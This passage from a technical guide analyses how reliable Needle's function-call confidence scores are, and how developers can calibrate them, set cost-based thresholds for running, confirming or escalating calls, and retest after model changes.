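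The result counts less against the score under strict exact match. Both calls added a heating or cooling mode that the user hadn't requested, so both are wrong. The third call, whose request gave no unit, added no mode. It is the only one of the three that is right under this rule, and it has the highest score. One badly ranked pair is also weak evidence about how well the score separates right calls from wrong ones, since even a good score misranks some pairs.

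Ndubuaku replied that cases like the "HN" example were why Needle had a confidence score: "the model knows when its wrong". Ndubuaku suggested replacing low-scoring outputs with a message that the model handles only function calls. That would have worked for "HN" and "potato", but not for the Celsius request or the sarcastic remark, whose scores were well above zero. Another reader asked for results from a reasonably large test set showing how reliably the score falls below a threshold when it should and stays above it otherwise.

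### Cactus's 6,120 test runs

A later Cactus guide, Shemet's *How to Design Tool Environments for Needle 2*, answers part of that question. It describes 6,120 runs in six settings: smart home control, customer support, field service, email, meetings and expense approval. Each setting had separate calibration, validation and hidden test sets. The tests varied the tools' descriptions, order and overlap, as well as the limits on argument values.

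Confidence did not reliably separate correct calls from incorrect ones. Some low-confidence calls were valid and others were false, and clean refusals scored at both ends of the range. Shemet concludes that developers should not use confidence to authorize an action. Software should check the function name, arguments, current permissions and task state before running a call, whatever its score.

This is a marked change from the launch claim that the model knows when it is wrong. It is also hard to reconcile with the Needle 2 model card's advice to choose a threshold and act on calls at or above it. The guide deserves more weight than the Hacker News examples because its tests covered many settings and included hidden test sets, and because Cactus had no commercial reason to publish an unfavourable result.

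Still, it is hard to tell how poorly the score separates right calls from wrong ones. Any imperfect score, even one with an AUROC of 0.9, gives low values to some right calls and some wrong ones. The guide doesn't include an AUROC, a count of right and wrong calls at low scores, or a breakdown by setting. The 6,120 runs also came from tests of different tool descriptions and orders, so they probably repeat many of the same requests and contain less information than 6,120 separate requests would.

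A reliability table, with the number of calls and the accuracy in each score band, would show how often calls with near-zero scores are wrong. Shemet's guide, the Needle 2 model card, Cactus Compute's launch page for Needle 2 and the Needle 3 page don't include one, although the model card and the Needle 3 page both describe the head as calibrated. The AUROCs that Cactus published for its Gemma 4 head don't cover tool calls.

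The guide does report accuracy, which depended heavily on how the developer wrote the tools. On the hidden tests, precise descriptions raised exact tool selection from 50.3% to 66.3%, and adding fixed options and numeric ranges raised it to 79%. The share of outputs with exactly the right arguments was 36.7% with descriptions alone and 63% with the added limits. Changing only the order of the tools shifted exact accuracy by as much as 12 percentage points.

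Shemet found no order that worked best everywhere. The guide recommends testing the original order, its reverse and a few shuffled versions, then keeping the best stable one and treating any later reordering as a change of model. The same caution should apply to the confidence score, because a new order changes the prompt the head reads and can change the call itself. An old test may therefore no longer show what a score below 0.1 means.

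### How often a near-zero call is wrong

The meaning of a near-zero score also depends on how often the model is right in the first place. Let q be the share of all calls that are right, w the share of wrong calls that score near zero, and c the share of right calls that do. Bayes' rule gives

P(wrong | near zero) = w(1 − q) / (w(1 − q) + cq)

On Google's Mobile Actions test, 63.7% of Needle 2's outputs were right under strict exact match, and nearly all of its outputs were calls. At that rate, 637 of 1,000 calls would be right and 363 wrong. Suppose 10% of right calls and 40% of wrong calls score near zero. These two rates are invented, because Cactus hasn't published the real ones. About 64 right calls and 145 wrong ones would then score near zero, so a near-zero call would be wrong about 69% of the time.

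If the model were right 90% of the time, 900 of 1,000 calls would be right and 100 would be wrong. Of these, 90 right calls and 40 wrong ones would score near zero, so a call with a near-zero score would be wrong only 31% of the time. The score would still distinguish right calls from wrong ones just as well, but there would be fewer wrong calls to find.

| Example | Calls that are right | Near-zero calls that are wrong |
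|---|---|---|
| Needle 2 on DroidCall | 36% | 88% |
| Needle 2 on Mobile Actions | 63.7% | 69% |
| A more accurate product | 80% | 50% |
| A very accurate product | 90% | 31% |

The DroidCall row uses 36% instead of the published accuracy of 17.0%, which also counts requests for which Needle 2 returned no call. To interpret a call's score, readers need the accuracy on only the requests that got a call. Cactus Compute's percentages work out to 34 right answers among 95 such requests.

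The odds that a call is wrong are the number of wrong calls divided by the number of right ones. A near-zero score multiplies those odds by w / c, where w is the share of wrong calls that score near zero and c is the share of right calls that do. In this example, w / c is 4. At 80% accuracy, the odds are 1 to 4 across all calls and even among calls with near-zero scores. If accuracy is above 80%, most calls with near-zero scores are right.

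At 63.7% accuracy, calls that score near zero will be wrong nine times out of ten only if a wrong call is about 16 times as likely as a right one to score that low. At 90% accuracy, it would have to be 81 times as likely. A low score can prove an error only if right calls almost never receive one, and Cactus found valid calls with low confidence, which is a reason to doubt that.

Improving the tools can therefore make a near-zero score a weaker sign of error. If accuracy rose from 36.7% to 63%, as exact-argument accuracy did in Shemet's tests, the share of near-zero calls that were wrong would fall from 87% to 70% under the same invented rates. If a new tool order raised accuracy from 60% to 72%, the share would fall from 73% to 61%. The rates could also change, so the developer has to measure them again with the final tools.

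This helps explain the Hacker News results. Many of the posted requests were nonsense or outside the range of the tools, so nearly every call was bound to be wrong, and a score near zero usually did mean a wrong call. In a home where people mostly ask for lights and timers, a larger share of the calls with that score would be right.

### Misreading zero and null

Some readers wondered whether a score of 0 meant success. This is an understandable mistake for programmers, since command-line programs conventionally return 0 when they succeed. Needle reports success in a separate `success` field.

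A score of 0 also doesn't prove that a call is wrong. *Finetuning* reports correct Spanish calls that scored 0.0. A Hacker News reader who tried German commands likewise found that the calls worked to some extent but that confidence suffered. In a Spanish-speaking household, software that discards every call with a score of 0 could discard many good ones.

A missing score can turn into a zero by accident. Fine-tuned Needle 2 models return `null`, meaning there is no estimate, but JavaScript converts `null` to 0 for comparisons, so the test `null < 0.7` is true. A web page that escalates every call scoring below 0.7 would therefore escalate every call from a fine-tuned model, without an error message. Python is safer because comparing `None` with 0.7 stops the program with an error.

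Typed languages can have the same problem. *needle_lib 0.1.1*, a third-party Rust package for Needle 2, can load fine-tuned weights but defines `confidence` as an ordinary decimal number, which can't be `null`. A package with this design has to either reject a response whose confidence is `null` or replace the `null` with a number. Making confidence optional, as *needle_lib* already does for the model's reasoning, would avoid the problem.

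A developer who works with a head directly can also mistake the probability of an error for the confidence. The raw output of Ndubuaku's Cactus Hybrid head is the probability of an error, so an output of 0.03 means a confidence of 0.97. Someone who treated 0.03 as the confidence would escalate the safest calls and run the most doubtful ones. A quick way to check which way a score runs is to try a few plain commands and a few nonsense words. With Needle's `confidence` field, the plain commands should usually score higher.

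A refusal can also get a high score. When the reader asked Needle 2 to unlock the doors, it returned an empty list with a confidence of 0.9492. That score applies to the decision to make no call, not to unlocking the doors. Software that checks only for a score above 0.7 might therefore tell the user "done" when nothing has happened.

The model responded to the request to call the cable company with an empty list, at a confidence of 0.4096, and its reasoning correctly noted that there was no tool for phone calls. The reader took the score to mean that the model was only 40% confident, which is fair if that means confidence in the refusal. But a low score on a refusal can't show which call, if any, the model should have made instead. Shemet found clean refusals at both ends of the range, so the score may not help much in deciding whether a refusal is right.

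Two scores that both run from 0 to 1 may still use the scale differently. In the documentation for Cactus's general engine, which also runs larger models, the default threshold for sending a request to the cloud is 0.5 if the model comes with a trained head, 0.92 for Gemma 4 without one, and usually 0.7 for other models. A response with a score of 0.6 would stay on the device in the first case and go to the cloud in the other two.

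*Sonus Needle Pathway Shadow*, a fine-tuned version of the first Needle, uses another score, called a margin, and accepts a route when the margin is at least 0.15. In one test, 27 of 48 cases passed, and all 27 were right. The 95% interval for accuracy among accepted cases is 88% to 100%. A value of 0.15 would look like a warning in Needle 2's `confidence` field, but here it is high enough to accept the route. The published figures don't show how many of the 21 cases below the cut-off were right.

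### Needle 3's floor and its exceptions

According to Cactus Compute, its engine has a built-in confidence cut-off of 0.1 with Needle 3. The engine withholds any call that scores below this and puts it in `suppressed_calls`, where the software can still read it.

Cactus removed an earlier engine's block on low-confidence responses in version 2.0.1. Needle 3's block is easier to work with because the software can still access the withheld call. If someone says "HN" and the model proposes locking the front door at a confidence of 0, nothing happens unless the software takes the call out of `suppressed_calls`.

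The floor withholds low-scoring calls whether they are right or wrong. If "near zero" in the earlier example means below 0.1, then at 63.7% accuracy the floor would withhold 145 wrong calls and 64 right ones out of every 1,000 calls. At 90% accuracy, it would withhold 40 wrong calls and 90 right ones, so it would still prevent wrong actions but would mostly interrupt good requests.

What happens next depends on the software. Cactus Compute's text advises developers to treat an empty result as a refusal, which would mean telling the user that the device can't do something the model may have understood correctly. The sample code on the same page handles this better:

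1. If there is a call in `function_calls` and its confidence is at least 0.7, run it.
2. Otherwise, if there is a call in either list, show it to the user and ask for confirmation.
3. If both lists are empty, tell the user that the device can't do it.

A developer should follow the code rather than the sentence, so that a user whose correct Spanish command scores 0 gets a question instead of a refusal. The drawback is an occasional odd question, such as whether to lock the front door after someone says "potato".

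Triggers, which are text patterns that a developer attaches to a tool, are an exception to the floor. If a request matches a trigger, the engine must produce a call to a tool whose trigger matches, and it releases the call even if its confidence is below 0.1. Cactus Compute's example is a `control_device` tool with a trigger that matches "turn", "switch", "power" or "flip", followed later in the sentence by "on" or "off".

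This would solve the television problem because "turn on the tv" matches the pattern, so the engine could no longer choose `lock_door` unless that tool also had a matching trigger. But "do not turn the heater on" matches as well, so the engine would have to produce a call to `control_device` and would release it even with a confidence of 0. This is a realistic risk, since Needle 2 already failed on "do not lock the door".

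A trigger can also hide other tools when a request has two parts. Cactus Compute warns that a match restricts the whole turn, so a broad trigger on the fan's tool could make the lighting tool unavailable for "switch the fan on and dim the kitchen lights". The suggested remedy is to exclude words such as "lights" and "doors" from the broad pattern. General tools like this one also need care because, in the tests in Shemet's guide, generic fallback tools sometimes led to an unrelated action when the model should have refused.

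The engine won't withhold a call to a tool with triggers, so the software has to check the confidence itself. For requests such as "do not turn the heater on", a check for negation may be more useful than the score. *needle_lib 0.1.1* lists a `validation` field that includes checks for negation and for statements the request doesn't support.

### When the list is empty

An empty `function_calls` list looks like a refusal, but it has several possible causes. Some leave a sign elsewhere in the response.

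| Cause | How to recognize it | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The engine failed or ran out of tokens | The error fields | Record a failed run and retry with more room |
| The model answered in text after a tool ran | `type` is `respond` | Show or use the answer |
| Needle 3 withheld a call below 0.1 | `suppressed_calls` contains a call | Ask for confirmation or escalate |
| The request lacked a required value | Compare the request with the schema | Ask for the missing value |
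| The right tool was not among the five in the prompt | Check the log of retrieved tools | Improve the descriptions or use fewer tools |
| The model refused by mistake | Compare with a reference answer | Escalate, or let the user rephrase |
| No declared tool fits | Compare with a reference answer | Tell the user |

Software can check the first three automatically and should do so before treating the result as a refusal. Shemet warns against counting an empty list as a successful refusal when the model ran out of tokens.

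When a request such as "set lights on" didn't name a room, Needle 2 filled one in anyway. Needle 3 is meant to leave out a required argument if the request gives no evidence for it and the schema has no default. Cactus Compute recommends setting a default for any argument that people often leave out. For lights, the default could be the room where the device is, but for a door lock it is safer to ask which door the user means.

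Retrieval failures, mistaken refusals and correct refusals can look identical in the response. In *Needle 2 — Automaticity V9 (negative result)*, the 306 mistaken refusals were as well-formed as the correct ones, and none had a confidence score.

To diagnose such cases, Shemet recommends saving the exact system prompt, the tool schemas in order, the list of retrieved tools, the raw response and the model version for every test run. If the right tool is missing from the retrieved list, the developer should check the tool names, descriptions and retrieval step. If the tool is there, the model failed to make the call.

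## Correcting the score and choosing when to act

A developer who has labelled a few hundred calls can correct the confidence score without changing the model. The developer uses the calibration set to fit a function that converts a raw score into an estimated probability that the call is right, then checks the function on the test set. In the 200-call example, half of the calls with a mean score of 0.03 were right, so a good correction turns 0.03 into about 0.50. This works only if the labelled requests resemble those the product will receive, an assumption that Guo and colleagues make for every method they compare.

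### Three ways to correct a score

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both work on the log-odds of the raw score, s:

logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

The log-odds are 0 for a score of 0.5, −3.48 for 0.03 and 3.18 for 0.96. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts log-odds back into a score between 0 and 1.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one positive number, T:

corrected score = σ(logit(s) / T)

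A T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves every score away from it. This T has nothing to do with the temperature that controls random sampling. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a slope, m, and adds a shift, k:

corrected score = σ(m × logit(s) + k)

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with no shift. Guo and colleagues found that it worked surprisingly well on most of their image and document classifiers, which is partly why it became popular.

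Isotonic regression fits a step function f that never decreases, rather than a fixed formula. It chooses the f with the smallest total squared error, Σ (f(s) − y)², where y is 1 for a right call and 0 for a wrong one. Where accuracy falls as the score rises, the method merges the neighbouring scores. Suppose only 18 of the 40 calls with a score of 0.30 had been right (45%), fewer than the 50% in the 0.03 band. Isotonic regression would have given both bands their combined accuracy, 48 out of 100.

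The next table shows all three methods applied to the 200 calls, with each call given its band's mean score. T, m and k are the values that make the observed labels most probable.

| Raw score | Share right | Temperature, T = 4.05 | Platt, m = 0.31, k = 0.95 | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
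| 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| ECE (0.229 before correction) | | 0.195 | 0.035 | 0 |

Temperature scaling barely helps because it can't move a score across 0.5. Scores in the two lowest bands stay below 0.5 at any temperature T, although at least half of their calls are right, and no choice of T brings the expected calibration error below 0.19. Platt scaling also adds a shift, so it can lift a near-zero score above 0.5.

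The zero error for isotonic regression is too low an estimate because it was measured on the same calls used to fit the method. The true accuracy of the 0.03 band could be anywhere from 38% to 62%, so new calls would show some error. Platt scaling has only two numbers to fit, so it is less likely to follow chance patterns in a small sample. With about 200 labelled calls, it is the safer method to start with.

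A score of exactly 0 has log-odds of minus infinity, so many programs replace it with a small number before applying the correction. With the Platt values above, the corrected score is 0.13 if that number is 0.0001 and 0.23 if it is 0.001. Needle 2 returned exactly 0 for many of the calls that people posted, so it is better to leave the zeros out of the fit and use their measured accuracy as the corrected score. Empty lists need a separate correction.

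### Stated confidence in eleven small models

Shen tested these corrections in August 2026 on eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options are common misconceptions. Each model wrote an answer letter and a whole number for its confidence. Shen fitted the corrections on 200 questions from each set and tested them on the remaining 1,271 ARC-Challenge questions and 617 TruthfulQA questions. All the models were quantised and ran on one laptop.

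In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the right option always came first, so choosing the first letter every time would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before running any model.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | AUROC | Raw ECE | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt | ECE, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, ARC | 33.7% | 0.522 | 0.497 | 0.168 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.477 | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.050 |
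| Gemma 3 1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.516 | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, ARC | 66.5% | 0.492 | 0.210 | 0.139 | 0.091 | 0.084 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ARC | 89.2% | 0.509 | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.655 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 |

The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both sets. Larger models had better raw calibration mainly because their accuracy rose towards that level. The AUROC ranged from 0.477 to 0.531 for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and the highest for any model was 0.655.

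Platt scaling reduced the calibration error in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and question set. The exception was Qwen2.5 14B on ARC, whose raw scores were already well calibrated. In the published figures, temperature scaling had a lower error than Platt scaling in six combinations, although Shen writes that Platt scaling dominates throughout. All six involved models of at least 1.5 billion parameters, and the margin was usually small. The large differences between the two methods were on the weakest models. For Gemma 3 1B on ARC, temperature scaling reduced the error from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

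Gemma's AUROC is only 0.516, so that 0.030 is less useful than it looks. The corrected score is probably about 25% for nearly every answer, which is accurate on average but doesn't help in deciding which answers to check.

These were multiple-choice questions, not tool calls, and the models wrote the scores themselves. Needle computes its score from a trained head and token probabilities, so we can't use Shen's figures to predict how well Needle would do. Shen's two proofs about corrections still apply to Needle because they hold for scores from any source.

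### Two limits of any correction

A correction can't improve the ranking if it is strictly increasing, meaning that a higher raw score always gets a higher corrected score. Call the correction g. For any two calls with raw scores s₁ and s₂,

s₁ > s₂ exactly when g(s₁) > g(s₂)

The correction doesn't change the AUROC, which depends only on which of two scores is higher. It also doesn't change the available combinations of coverage and risk, because a threshold of g(t) on the corrected scores selects exactly the same calls as a threshold of t on the raw scores. In the 200-call example, acting on corrected scores of at least 0.60 runs the same 140 calls as acting on raw scores of at least 0.30.

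Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling when its slope is positive, as it was in all of Shen's fits. Isotonic regression can map different scores to the same value, which leaves fewer thresholds to choose from. In Shen's tests, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence values from 20.2 to 5.3, and sometimes left only one.

The proof covers a single correction applied to every call, but separate corrections for each tool can change the overall ranking. If a raw score of 0.03 means an 83% chance of being right for `set_lights` and 17% for `lock_door`, two calls with that score tie before correction, and the `set_lights` call ranks higher afterwards. The improvement comes from the function name, which wasn't used in the raw score.

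Shen's other proof concerns temperature scaling alone. Suppose every raw score is above one half, but fewer than half of the answers are right. Then:

1. The log-odds of every score are positive, because s > 1/2.
2. Dividing a positive number by a positive T leaves it positive.
3. So every corrected score is still above one half, and so is their mean.
4. The ECE is at least the gap between the mean score and the accuracy, because merging all the bands into one can only lower it.

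Therefore, for every T,

ECE > 1/2 − accuracy

Gemma 3 1B got 25.5% of the ARC questions right, so the floor is 0.245, and the best temperature gave 0.262. Eight of the 22 combinations had this problem.

If every raw score is below one half but most of the calls are right, temperature scaling can't fix the scores. A developer who finds that most calls scored below 0.1 are right should use Platt scaling or isotonic regression instead.

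### A threshold from gains and losses

A corrected score says how likely a call is to be right, but not whether to run it. The threshold that Subramani and colleagues used to test MICE assumed that a right call always gains 1 credit, but some actions are worth more to the user than others. Let b be the gain from a right action, c the loss from a wrong one and p the corrected probability. Running the call is worth p × b − (1 − p) × c on average, so it is better than doing nothing when

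p > c / (b + c)

Suppose that turning on the right lamp gains the user 1 credit and turning on the wrong one loses 0.5, because someone has to switch it off again. The threshold for acting is then 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33. Unlocking a door on request also gains 1 credit, but unlocking it by mistake loses 49, so the threshold is 49 / 50, or 0.98.

If all 200 calls are for lamps, the software should run every one, even those with a raw score of 0.03, because they have a 50% chance of being right. Running everything earns 138 − 62 × 0.5 = 107 credits. Software that compared the raw scores with 0.33 would run only the two highest bands and earn 84 − 16 × 0.5 = 76 credits. If all the calls unlocked doors, none should run, because even the best band is right only 90% of the time.

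A developer with one tool and fixed penalties for errors could skip the correction and choose the raw-score threshold that performs best on the calibration set under those penalties. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends this for classifiers that rank well but give extreme probabilities. Correction is more useful when several tools have different penalties, because a corrected probability means the same thing for every tool.

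Elkan also warns against measuring gains and losses from different starting points, and recommends measuring them all from the situation just before the decision. A developer might count a gain of 1 for turning on the right lamp and a loss of 1 for withholding that call, since the user stays in the dark. This counts the same benefit twice, because the user was already in the dark before the decision. It would lower the lamp threshold from 0.33 to 0.5 / 2.5, or 0.20.

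The sample code for Needle 3 runs any call that scores at least 0.7, whatever the tool. Even with a perfectly calibrated score, that threshold suits only tools for which a wrong call does about 2.3 times as much harm as a right call does good. Ye and colleagues consider it impractical in general to set different thresholds for different kinds of request. Setting a threshold for each tool is easier, because the software can read the function name in the call.

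### The price of asking

Software usually has a third choice, which is to ask the user or a larger model. Suppose that asking costs e credits and always leads to the right action. It is then worth b − e, and running the call without asking is better when

(1 − p) × (b + c) < e, or equivalently p > 1 − e / (b + c)

The left side of the first formula is the chance of an error multiplied by how much more an error costs than a correct result. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold and proves that no other threshold has a lower expected cost when the probabilities are calibrated. *CASEL* (2026) gives some experimental support for multiplying error probability by cost. In its controlled tests, ranking an agent's actions by estimated error probability times estimated consequence halved the average harm from the actions the agent ran, compared with ranking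 by error probability alone.

| | Lamp | Door lock |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a right call (b) | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from a wrong call (c) | 0.5 | 49 |
| Run rather than do nothing | above 0.33 | above 0.98 |
| Run rather than ask, if asking costs 0.3 | above 0.80 | above 0.994 |
| Run rather than ask, if asking costs 0.9 | above 0.40 | above 0.982 |

When asking the user a question deducts 0.3 credits, the software should run only the top band of lamp calls and ask about the other 140. This earns 51 + 140 × 0.7 = 149 credits, compared with 107 from running everything. When a question deducts 0.9, perhaps because the user is driving, running everything is better again. Whether to run a lamp call with a raw score of 0.03 therefore depends on the deduction for asking, even though the call has a 50% chance of being right in both cases.

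A larger model can also be wrong. If it gets a share r of the escalated requests right, and its mistakes cost the same, the small model should act when

p > r − e / (b + c)

With r = 0.85 and e = 0.3, the lamp threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.65. For the lock, even a larger model that is right 95% of the time is not accurate enough. Letting it decide would be worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 49 − 0.3 = −1.8 credits, which is worse than doing nothing, so doubtful lock calls should go to a person. In both cases, r must be the larger model's accuracy on the escalated requests, which are often harder than average.

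DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if every score is too high by the same amount, the software behaves as if its threshold were lower by that amount and runs too many calls. If the scores are too low, it asks too often. The expected loss from these decisions rises with the size of the calibration error in either direction.

Their experiments are also a reason not to let a language model make the comparison itself. They told eight models, including the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, how accurate a prediction was and asked whether to act on it or escalate it. The accuracy at which a model switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting ranged from about 53% to above 100%, so some models would escalate most predictions even if every prediction were right. Model size didn't predict this threshold. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as an escalation only raised the rate at which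 it made the better choice from 62.0% to 63.9%. Fine-tuning on worked calculations brought the rate to nearly 100%, but one line of ordinary code can do the same calculation.

### How many right calls are enough

A threshold that worked on a small test may have been lucky. The fine-tuned Needle described in *Sonus Needle Pathway Shadow* accepted 27 of 48 test cases, and all 27 were right. To see what this proves, suppose the true error rate among accepted calls is u. The chance of 27 right calls in a row is (1 − u)²⁷. Setting this to 5% gives

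u = 1 − 0.05^(1/27) = 0.105

A model with a 10.5% error rate would still get a perfect result on this test one time in twenty, so the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is no higher than 10.5%. That limit is far too high for controlling a lock, though it may be acceptable for a lamp.

This is the Clopper-Pearson bound for zero errors. With x errors among n accepted calls, the bound is the error rate at which the chance of seeing x errors or fewer is exactly 5%. In Python, `scipy.stats.beta.ppf(0.95, x + 1, n - x)` computes it. Like the Wilson interval, it works for small samples, but it is more cautious, and the true confidence is often a little above 95%. (The interval of 88% to 100% given earlier for the same 27 calls is slightly wider because it allows for error on both sides.)

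The next table shows how many accepted calls a developer has to label to prove that the error rate is below a given limit.

| Limit on the error rate | Calls needed with no errors | Calls needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

In the 200-call example, 6 of the 60 calls in the top band are wrong. The observed error rate is 10%, but the bound is about 19%.

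The bound holds for a threshold that the developer chose in advance. If someone tries ten thresholds and keeps the best, that threshold may have done well by luck. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of thresholds tried. With ten candidates, 27 right calls out of 27 would guarantee only an error rate below 17.8%. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) introduced an algorithm that searches for a threshold in this way, given a target error rate and a required confidence level.

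Shen applied the Clopper-Pearson bound to the small models, with this adjustment for trying several thresholds. A model received a certificate if some threshold kept its error rate below the limit at 95% confidence. With a limit of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations passed.

| Model and questions | Share answered | Error rate on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
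| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

No model passed with a limit of 10%, even though Qwen2.5 14B made only 8.1% errors on the ARC test. The 200 calibration questions were too few to prove that its error rate was below the limit. Luck in the calibration set probably mattered at the 20% limit too, because Gemma 3 12B received no certificate on ARC, while Qwen2.5 7B, which was slightly less accurate there, did. The ARC certificates also depended mostly on the models' overall accuracy, since both Qwen models answered nearly every question and their confidence scores were used to rule out very few answers.

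A certificate for all tools together can hide a high error rate on a dangerous tool. If 10 of 1,000 accepted calls are wrong, the overall error rate is 1%. But if 20 of those calls unlock a door, all 10 errors could be among them, and half of the unlocking calls would be wrong. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found this problem in tests of attacks that use text in emails or web pages to change a tool call's arguments. About 12% of the arguments specified a target, such as the account that receives a payment, so a 1% limit on violations across all arguments could allow violations in about 8% of the targets. They therefore set a separate limit and threshold for each type of argument, and pool the types that are too rare to test alone.

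For the lock in the earlier example, a mistake is so much worse than having to ask that the software should run a call only if the error rate is below 0.6%. Showing that would take 498 labelled unlocking calls with no errors. Until a developer has those, the software should always ask before it unlocks the door.

### When a correction goes out of date

Corrections and thresholds are specific to a model and a kind of request. The best temperature for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.97 on ARC, which barely changes its scores, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which changes them a lot. When Shen applied thresholds that met the 20% limit on ARC to TruthfulQA, all five models exceeded the limit by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Fitting a new temperature for each set reduced Gemma 3 12B's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9. Llama 3.1 8B stayed about 30 points over because its scores barely separated right answers from wrong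 ones on TruthfulQA.

If only the mix of easy and hard requests changes, the developer may be able to adjust the correction without refitting it. Elkan proves a formula for this, which is simplest in terms of odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

new odds for a call = old odds × (new overall odds / old overall odds)

In the earlier case where the 200-call model made nine times as many errors on harder requests, the overall odds of a right call fall to a ninth. A corrected score of 0.50 then becomes 10%, and 0.90 becomes 50%, the same results as counting the calls directly. The developer needs only the new overall accuracy, which takes fewer labels than a new correction. But the formula assumes that right calls and wrong calls each keep the same spread of scores as before. New weights or new tool descriptions could easily break that assumption.

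Quantisation, which rounds a model's weights, is one such change. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) quantised two small Qwen3 models and tested them on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They used the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence score.

| Model and precision | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, 16 bits | 49.4% | 0.676 | 0.182 | 0.687 |
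| Qwen3 0.6B, 6 bits | 51.2% | 0.679 | 0.167 | 0.686 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 4 bits | 35.1% | 0.683 | 0.332 | 0.560 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 16 bits | 67.4% | 0.914 | 0.240 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 4 bits | 61.8% | 0.902 | 0.284 | 0.750 |

At 4 bits, the smaller model lost 14 points of accuracy while its mean confidence stayed almost the same, so a developer who watched only the scores would have missed the drop. Rounding to 6 bits did no harm, and rounding to 4 bits harmed the larger model much less. Khan and colleagues used the simplest kind of rounding on models that were already trained, whereas Cactus Compute trains Needle with the rounding in place, so Needle's shipped weights shouldn't have the same problem. However, the quick way to fine-tune Needle 3 produces a 4-bit file, while the shipped model uses 2 bits, so a tuned model can differ from the original in both its weights and its precision.

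A new correction can repair part of the damage. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that successfully recalibrated quantised models. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), the error rate stayed below a 10% limit at 16, 8 and 4 bits because the threshold came from a separate calibration run at each precision. As a result, one of the three models answered fewer questions at 4 bits. But no strictly increasing correction can restore the AUROC that Qwen3 0.6B lost, so the developer has to remeasure both separation and calibration.

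### From the response to the action

The following procedure works for Needle or any other small model that returns a call and a score.

1. **Check the call in code, whatever its score.** The software should confirm that the run finished, the function exists, the values are in range, the device is real and the user has permission. It should also check the current state, since a call to unlock the door makes no sense while the alarm is on. The Sonus software validates every call against the steps available at that point, even when the model is confident.

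2. **Handle missing scores separately.** If the score is `null`, the software should ask the user or use the tool's measured accuracy in place of a score.

3. **Correct the score and compare it with the tool's own threshold.** If the corrected probability is high enough, run the call. With Needle 3, this includes the calls in `suppressed_calls`, since the engine's floor applies to the raw score.

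4. **Confirm or escalate the doubtful calls.** A question should name the action and its target, such as "Turn on the bedroom lights?", so that the user can spot a wrong room. A larger model is a good choice when it is clearly more accurate on these requests and a mistake is cheap. For locks, payments and deletions, ask a person every time until there are enough labelled calls to justify anything else.

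5. **Keep labelling a sample, with extra low-scoring calls.** For example, a developer could label every call below 0.1 and one in twenty of the others, weighted in the same way as in the original test set. Some of the labels have to come from calls that ran without a question, or confident mistakes will never appear in the data. A user's "yes" to a confirmation is a useful label but not a perfect one, because people sometimes tap it without reading. Before launch, the developer can collect labels safely by running the small model in the background, as Sonus does, while a larger model stays in control.

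6. **Retest after every change.** This includes new tools, reworded descriptions, a different tool order, fine-tuning, a different number of layers, a new engine version and new quantisation. Run the stored test requests again, label the outputs that changed, and compare the accuracy, the AUROC and the share of right calls below 0.1 with the previous values. If they have moved by more than chance would explain, fit a new correction and choose new thresholds before releasing the change.
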